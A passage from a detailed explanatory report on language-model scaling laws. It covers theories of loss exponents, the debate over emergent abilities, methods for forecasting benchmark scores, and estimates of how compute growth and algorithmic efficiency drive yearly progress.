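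Changing the network also tests the theories. On the manifold account, a new architecture makes little difference to the exponent unless it finds a simpler description of the data. If the one-third law comes from the difficulty of concentrating attention, replacing attention with a mechanism that needs less concentration should make the loss fall faster. A developer could also keep training on the same text. If the amount of distinct text sets the limit, the loss should level off. Liu and Gore expect it to keep falling for longer, provided the text is varied enough, because they think pretraining is limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of data.

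Both sides may be right about different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of language govern the early stage, when a model's predictions are still spread over many options, and that the one-third law applies once the predictions narrow. That would explain why Cagnetta's small experiments gave lower exponents than Chinchilla. Someone could test this by following one large model through training, with the floor properly estimated, to see whether its exponent rises from below 0.2 to about one third. The one-third law has the better evidence for large language models, largely because its proponents have looked inside such models and found the predicted growth. But that evidence falls well short of showing that no change of data or design can change the exponents.

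### What follows for surprise and for limits

All of these theories make a steady trend unsurprising. A long tail of rare patterns would produce one, and so would a softmax that has to become ever sharper. Because so many mechanisms lead to a power law, observing one is only weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and the trend's existence does not depend on any single theory being correct. The particular exponent is less expected, since only Cagnetta's theory and the universality hypothesis predict its value for language in advance, and their predictions differ.

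They also differ on whether developers can improve the rate. If the data determines the exponent, choosing better data might raise it. Maloney and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and others in which careful selection of training examples made the error fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues think that another class of architectures might learn from less text, as one kind of network already does on artificial languages. If universality holds, developers would instead have to find a design that avoids the present mechanisms altogether. Liu and colleagues leave open whether that is possible. Language may not need all the freedom that attention gives a network, in which case a more constrained design could learn faster. Or picking out a few relevant facts from many may be an unavoidable part of intelligence, and slow for any learner.

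Every theory includes the floor, but they differ on what might flatten the curve before it reaches the floor. In the spectral theory, the curve flattens when the data have no more structure to learn. In Cagnetta's theory, it could flatten when a model can already use its whole context. The one-third law has no such stopping point above the floor, as long as training continues and the network still has to become sharper. None of the theories gives a number for where the curve would bend in today's models.

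### Why a power law does not explain abilities

One objection to all of these explanations is that if simple statistics of the data, or the mechanics of softmax, are enough to produce the curve, then the curve is not evidence that a model is learning anything intelligent. Maloney's solvable model has random inner features and learns no useful representations, yet it shows the same kind of scaling. A transformer trained on random walks improves just as smoothly and learns only which points are linked. Someone could build a meaningless dataset with the same spectrum as human text, and a large model trained on it would presumably become excellent at predicting that dataset and be useless for anything else.

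The objection is partly valid, because spectra and correlations between pairs of tokens leave out most of what makes language meaningful, such as the way sentences build on one another in an argument. A theory can therefore get the exponent right without explaining why a model that predicts text well can also write a program. But falling loss and growing abilities can still be connected. Knowledge of mathematics or physics helps a model predict the next line of a proof or of a conversation between physicists, though it does not help with predicting a random walk. The abilities depend on what the text contains and on what a network must learn to predict it, so the link between loss and abilities needs separate evidence.

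## How a falling loss turns into new abilities

A model's loss is averaged over many tokens, most of which have little to do with any one ability. When a model learns to add three-digit numbers, it gets better at predicting the few passages that contain such sums, but its average loss barely changes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Its clearest example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent.

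Loss and abilities are closely connected when models train on the same text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at many points during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Loss and score were related in much the same way in another 28 small models trained on different amounts of text.

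On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than chance until its loss reached about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's text, so it cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97.

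### Small errors over many steps

Delayed gains are easiest to understand for tasks with many steps, where one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and mistakes are independent, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the probability for each step rises to 0.999, the model completes the task 90 percent of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success at 0.99 per step | Success at 0.999 per step |
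|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

In this example, the penalty per step falls from 0.010 to 0.001. The chance of completing a task with n steps and an average penalty of ℓ per step is e^(−nℓ), so the longest task the model completes at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 692. This is one reason time horizons can lengthen quickly while the loss hardly changes.

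However, this arithmetic alone does not explain a sudden jump. For success to rise from 10 to 90 percent, nℓ has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of 22, whatever the length of the task. If ℓ fell with compute as slowly as the reducible loss does, with an exponent of 0.178, a 22-fold fall would take over 30 million times as much compute. Models would need more compute to begin succeeding at a longer task, but their success rate would rise no more steeply against the logarithm of compute.

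A real jump also requires the model to improve much faster at the relevant steps than at text in general. GPT-3's addition seems to be such a case. If we treat its accuracies of 8 and 80 percent as the probabilities of a correct answer, the penalty for the whole answer fell from 2.5 to 0.22, about elevenfold, as the model became 13.5 times as large. The same increase in size shrinks the model term in the corrected Chinchilla formula by a factor of only 2.5.

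In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent. It may make several for the same reason, or correct some of them. If it makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective success rate per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the ability. They collected dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and to do sums with four or five digits at about 3 × 10²³.

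The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

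Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer to be entirely correct.

The main challenge came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. If a model gets each of n digits right with probability p, and earns a point only when every digit is right, its average score is about pⁿ. If the researcher instead counts wrong digits, the model averages n(1 − p) of them, which falls steadily as p rises.

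Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, scores improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

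Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, where over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The percentage alone is weak evidence, because it depends partly on how often researchers use those scores. Rescoring the same models is a better test. When they rescored LaMDA, another Google model, with a measure based on the probabilities it gave to each option, its jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

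Their critique explains many of the reported jumps, but the useful ability can still appear suddenly. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with three of its four digits right. A smoother measure helps with forecasting only if researchers track it in advance and know how it relates to the result people care about.

Some jumps also remain under smoother measures. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and the Chinese examination stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, a squared error over all the options, improved earlier. But it also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, so it can improve without the model getting better at the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the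 choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

### When the outcome depends on luck

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly contradicts both sides. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers while the rest mostly failed, with few in between.

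As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seed. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with the penalty on the worst-predicted token, so scoring alone did not create the split. There was also a real minimum size, since no run was highly successful until the networks reached three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

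Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team reset the last part of an existing model, Qwen2.5, with 80 different seeds and trained it further on text that was 10 percent MMLU questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version again split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the multiple-choice answer format, and the other scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format in every run. Resetting part of a model is only a rough substitute for training a new one, and answering in the right format is a modest ability. But if large models behave the same way, a forecast should give the probability that a run acquires an ability, and a developer who trains one model cannot tell whether the result was typical.

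### Forecasting a score in two steps

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay for its training. A common method first predicts the loss from compute, using a curve like those fitted to Chinchilla, and then predicts the task score from the loss. For the second step, forecasters often use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

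Here g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The table combines the corrected Chinchilla curve with an invented test, for which g = 25 percent, L₀ = 1.92 and k = 40.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.97 | 33% |
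| 10 | 1.92 | 62% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 85% |

The score rises most between the second and third rows, although the loss falls less there than between the first two. In the middle of the range, the forecast is also very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. At ten times Chinchilla's compute, an error of 0.02, or about 1 percent, would change the predicted score from 62 percent to 47 or 76 percent. The two published fits of the Chinchilla formula disagree by more than 0.02.

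*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the second step assumes that the average loss is enough to predict every task score and that a logistic curve describes the relation. The first assumption is doubtful when the training text changes. A model trained mostly on code and a model trained on novels may have the same average loss on a mixed text but very different abilities. Some forecasters therefore use the loss on the task's answers as the middle step, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Training after pretraining adds another difficulty because it can raise task scores considerably without any change in pretraining compute.

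### Common factors across benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced the loss with a summary of a model's scores on standard tests. They collected scores for 77 published models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97 percent.

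Within each model family, the general factor rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though families needed different amounts of compute to reach a given level. Ruan and colleagues could therefore put all the models on one scale and fit a logistic curve relating the factors to performance on a harder task. Using many more models than earlier studies had, they found that several jumps from Wei's list were steep but smooth curves.

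Ruan and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting most of the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. On four of Wei's emergent tasks, the factors predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than compute did. The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many rounds, from the results of weaker models. They also published their formulas in May 2024, before the next models appeared, and later reported that the forecasts held for 20 models released by September.

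The published forecasts are good evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not yet exist. But the method needs a model's scores on the standard tests to predict its score on another task. To forecast a model's ability before training it, a developer must first predict the factors from compute, which adds another source of error.

### How often forecasts fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how many tasks scale predictably. Only 18, or 39 percent, closely followed the simple curve that the earlier study had proposed. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in a sudden S-shape.

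Lourie and colleagues based this figure on the shapes of complete curves. They did not fit each curve to small models and measure its error on larger ones, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* nevertheless cites it as evidence that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. Lourie and colleagues also counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although Ruan's method predicts them. A suitable method may therefore be able to forecast more than 39 percent of tasks. The share could also be lower, since a curve that fits all the data well may still have been hard to identify from the small models alone.

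Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up their studies. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on code instead of web text, the training dataset that had looked better for one question-answering task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On a common-sense test, scores followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in the other, which used a different number of answer options. A reading test showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

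Later work suggests that ability is more predictable under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability even when the architecture and tokenizer change, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when one team controls the training. Developers can keep conditions fixed within a series of experiments, but this is much harder over several years, as they change their data and methods.

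### Curves that bend or turn round

If a task's score stays flat and then rises, a single power law cannot describe both stretches. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being increased, such as compute or data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. When x is far below d, the final bracket is close to 1 and the slope is c₀, which is zero if performance is still at chance. When x is far above d, the bracket is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is.

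Caballero and colleagues tested this formula and four simpler ones on data beyond the range used for fitting. It gave the best forecast on 15 of 20 language tasks, while the next best formulas were each best on 2. But the best of five forecasts can still be inaccurate, and a curve with enough bends can fit almost any smooth data.

In their experiment with four-digit addition, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included data from well beyond that bend, from runs with at least 720 examples. Each point was also the average of over 1,000 training runs, which removed most of the luck that Zhao and colleagues describe. If the bend lies beyond every model trained so far, a developer planning a very large model has neither data from past the bend nor so many runs to average.

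Larger models do worse on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), by McKenzie and colleagues, analyses 11 such tasks collected through a public contest. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), one reason is that a larger model can become better at imitating undesirable patterns in its training text or at following a misleading cue. Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting what people write, including the misconceptions they often repeat.

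These declines often reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that scores on six of the 11 contest tasks fell and then rose again in sufficiently large models. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, scores on all 11 tasks either levelled off or rose. Zhao and colleagues found another cause of decline in one of their artificial tasks. The average score dipped over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs did not get worse.

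Inverse scaling still appears in ordinary tests, though. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark studied. Selecting problems because larger models fail on them exaggerates the size of the effect, but the pattern appears in four families of models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Overall scores can still rise with model size because larger models gain more on the remaining problems than they lose on these.

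### Why averages are easier to forecast than dates

Average performance over many tasks improves more smoothly than performance on individual tasks because the jumps on each task happen at different scales, as in Michaud's artificial task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Ruan's general factor is an average of this kind, and within a family of models it follows compute closely.

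Forecasting when a single ability will appear requires predicting the loss, knowing the loss at which the ability begins, and allowing for differences between training runs. The date also depends on how people use the model. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) improved answers to mathematics problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. A forecast based on direct answers would have missed that gain.

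On this evidence, forecasters can be fairly confident that larger models of the same kind will do better on a broad set of tasks, but much less confident about when they will acquire a particular ability. Forecasts of a particular ability improve once some models score slightly above chance, because forecasters can then fit the curve to the beginning of the rise.

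## What the yearly pace of improvement is made of

Average performance across many tasks has risen quickly since 2020, yet scaling curves show that very large increases in compute bring small gains. The philosopher Toby Ord describes this mismatch in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025).

### Poor returns and fast progress

Ord starts from the Kaplan group's curve, on which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Since 1/0.050 is 20, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. This is hard to see on the graph because the horizontal axis spans many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. In his view, better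 methods divide the compute needed for a given result by some factor, but the next improvement still takes as large a multiple as before.

The factor of a million depends on measuring the total loss, including the floor that no model can remove. A constant floor makes a loss curve bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Ord takes this bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign of even worse scaling. Under the corrected formula, the floor accounts for 1.82 of the total loss of 1.97 at Chinchilla's size, so even a perfect model would lower the total by only 8 percent.

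Subtracting a floor changes the Kaplan figure a great deal. If the floor on that group's text were also about 1.8, a fall in total loss from 6 to 3 would be a fall in reducible loss from 4.2 to 1.2. The exponent would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.05, and halving the reducible loss would take about 2,000 times the compute. That text may have a different floor, so this calculation is only an illustration. Even in the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, which is a lot for that gain by ordinary standards.

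Another reply is that a lower loss is valuable for what it lets a model do. A slightly lower error rate per step can make much longer tasks possible, and Ord accepts that the financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures. But he is sceptical of the strongest version of this reply. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) discusses a pair of OpenAI graphs in which the company's compute and revenue both triple each year. Ord points out that if compute caused the revenue, the exponent linking them would have to be almost exactly 1, and stay there while the company moved from larger pretraining runs to other uses of compute. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. The graphs are weak evidence about the value of scaling because they don't show whether compute drives revenue or the reverse.

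Ord himself resolves this by separating progress per year from progress per unit of resources. When the Kaplan curve appeared, the largest training runs cost far less than a big company could pay. Developers could therefore multiply their compute every year, which produced fast progress even though the return on each multiplication was poor.

### Growth accounting

The loss formula makes this resolution exact. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If effective compute grows by a factor G in a year, the reducible loss shrinks by a factor G^(−0.178). In logarithms, the pace is a product of two numbers:

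yearly rate of decline = 0.178 × ln G, where ln G = ln(growth of compute) + ln(growth of efficiency)

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because 15^(−0.178) is about 0.62, the reducible loss then falls by 38 percent a year. If effective compute only doubled each year, the reducible loss would fall by 12 percent.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Years to halve it |
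|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 38% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | none | 5 times | 25% | 2.4 |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 23% | 2.7 |
| none | 3 times | 3 times | 18% | 3.5 |
| 2 times | none | 2 times | 12% | 5.6 |

A steady yearly percentage therefore needs inputs that grow exponentially. Suppose instead that a developer keeps the same methods and adds one unit of compute each year, going from 1 unit to 2, then 3, then 4. The reducible loss falls by 12 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. The curve relating loss to compute has not changed, but the improvement would look as though it were running out on a graph against time.

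The third row of the table corresponds to an objection in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post accepts that returns are poor and that spending cannot keep multiplying. But if methods become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware delivers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, effective compute still grows tenfold every 1.6 years, even when spending on AI stays a constant share of the economy. With the Chinchilla exponent, this gives a little over half the pace of the first row. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without the growth in spending.

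The exponent is uncertain too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 on small transformers after subtracting a loss floor of 1.9. They used different text and split it into tokens differently. With their exponent, the same fifteenfold growth would remove only 22 percent of the reducible loss a year.

### How fast training compute has grown

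Training compute is the easier of the two inputs to measure, because estimates rest on known quantities such as model size, training text and hardware. Epoch AI compiles these estimates for notable models. Ord uses its figure for growth of about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 4.1 times by Sevilla and Roldán. An earlier study by Sevilla and others found that compute had doubled about every six months, which is also about 4 times a year. The trend is steeper when fitted only to the best model at each date than when fitted to all notable models.

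If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, the reducible loss falls by 36 percent a year, close to the 38 percent in the example. If better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 of the growth in compute, bigger budgets and longer training runs must supply the remaining factor of 3. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from decisions to spend more. How long spending can keep growing is a separate question from the shape of the curve.

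### How fast methods have improved

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly from a dataset in the same way, so they usually estimate it as a residual, the part of the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Any errors in the rest of the calculation therefore affect the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity from the growth in output that extra labour and machinery do not explain.

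The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which N and D are replaced with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date. If two models had the same size and amount of text, they attributed the newer one's lower loss to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people often round to 3.

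Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it supplied the larger share of the growth in effective compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also compared pairs of models and divided the improvement in performance among the factors that contributed to it, averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By that method, 60 to 95 percent of the gains came from larger models and more data.

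They warn that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain anywhere near 22,000. Compute and publication date also rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill argues that correcting for this correlation may shrink the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The method also can't distinguish a better training procedure from better training text, since both reduce the amount of data a model seems to need.

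*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loss with a capability score computed from many benchmarks. It assumes the score equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the methods. To find k, it compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the methods stay the same. It then measures how quickly b rose among the best models. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

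The range around that figure is 1 to 50 times, mainly because k is so uncertain. A small k means extra compute explains little of the progress, so the calculation credits more to methods. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20 times. Each value of k comes from only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

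A still higher estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. For each level of ability, its author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year between 2023 and 2025, and by about 60 times a year in a weighted average that relied on the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

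This is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a larger model has already done. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model's training compute then leaves out much of the compute behind its ability, which is why Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models. MIRI also counts training after pretraining, which the 2024 study left out. The higher figure therefore helps show how soon a known ability can be reproduced with little compute, but using it as the efficiency term for frontier models would probably overstate the pace.

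*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, are similar only by coincidence. Two of them measure how quickly the cost of training a model falls, and the third measures how quickly the cost of running one falls.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the improvements behind it. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the leading design for language before 2017), made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even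 with published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5.

A little algebra shows why the advantage grows. Suppose the old design's reducible loss falls as C^(−p) and the new design's as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

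gain is proportional to C^(q/p − 1)

For example, if p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.25. If developers multiply their compute by 4.1 every year, the measured efficiency of the new design rises by 42 percent a year, even with no inventions after the switch.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and attribute a gain of 352 times to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 times to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6 times to the remaining changes. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The result also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern transformers gains 63 percent in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but only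 an initial factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

Direct experiments show that most changes help small models only modestly. The figure of 352 is less certain, because it is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from tiny models, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain when the team raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25 percent. The experiments only partly support Ord's claim that better methods lower the coefficient and leave the exponent alone. Changes made since 2017 hardly affected the exponent, but the transformer seems to have raised it.

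If these results hold for large models, the two inputs in the growth accounting are not independent, and slower growth in compute would also slow the measured gain in efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their companies kept scaling, and that with compute fixed they might have found different improvements. There is no historical test of this, because compute has never stopped growing.

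### Better data or better models

Gundlach's team compared losses on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the benefit of better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate that benefit from improvements in the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger set that a trained classifier had filtered for quality.

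They trained models with different combinations of recipes and collections, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by their losses. For each newer recipe or collection, they found the least compute needed to match the score of the 2019 version. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes over the same period had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

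When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two separate figures gives 44. They also report that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the collection explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, and conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The joint figure fits poorly with that conclusion, because independent gains in compute should multiply. Either the gains overlap or noise has distorted some of the estimates. The grid behind the 88 percent used only one training run for each combination.

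The headline ratio also depends on the experiment's scale and choice of test. The experiment's largest compute budget was about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, because these have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many advances in model design keep very large training runs stable, so they have little effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the chosen test, OLMES, the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because the OLMES questions are about ordinary English prose. Gundlach's team cites another comparison of datasets, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

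Better data therefore probably explains much of the progress of small models on easy tests, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 should not be applied to frontier models. The table compares the estimates.

| Study | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Scores of small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, rebuilt from separate changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
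| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, fitted to 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks, frontier models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with known abilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Because the exponent is small, these disagreements have less effect on the predicted loss. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 2.1-fold efficiency gain implies that the reducible loss falls 32 percent a year, and a 6-fold gain implies 43 percent. The comparison is rough because a gain measured on benchmarks may not equal the gain in loss.

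### Post-training and longer reasoning

The loss formula doesn't capture some of the progress since 2024. In post-training, developers train a pretrained model further, often by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Reasoning models learn through this training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training and these longer chains of reasoning raise scores without lowering the pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If efficiency triples each year, that equals about two years of progress in methods.

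Developers pay for pretraining once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer chains of thought productively, and that answers of a fixed length improve much less. If he is right, a rising benchmark score partly reflects more spending per question. That spending can still have lasting effects, because developers can train later models on the longer answers.

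Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord adds that benchmarks have therefore become less representative of untested abilities. He expects the boost to progress from extra compute since 2020 to weaken by roughly half, though he allows that a new way of using compute could take over.

### The measured pace

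Any single benchmark covers too narrow a range to show progress over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

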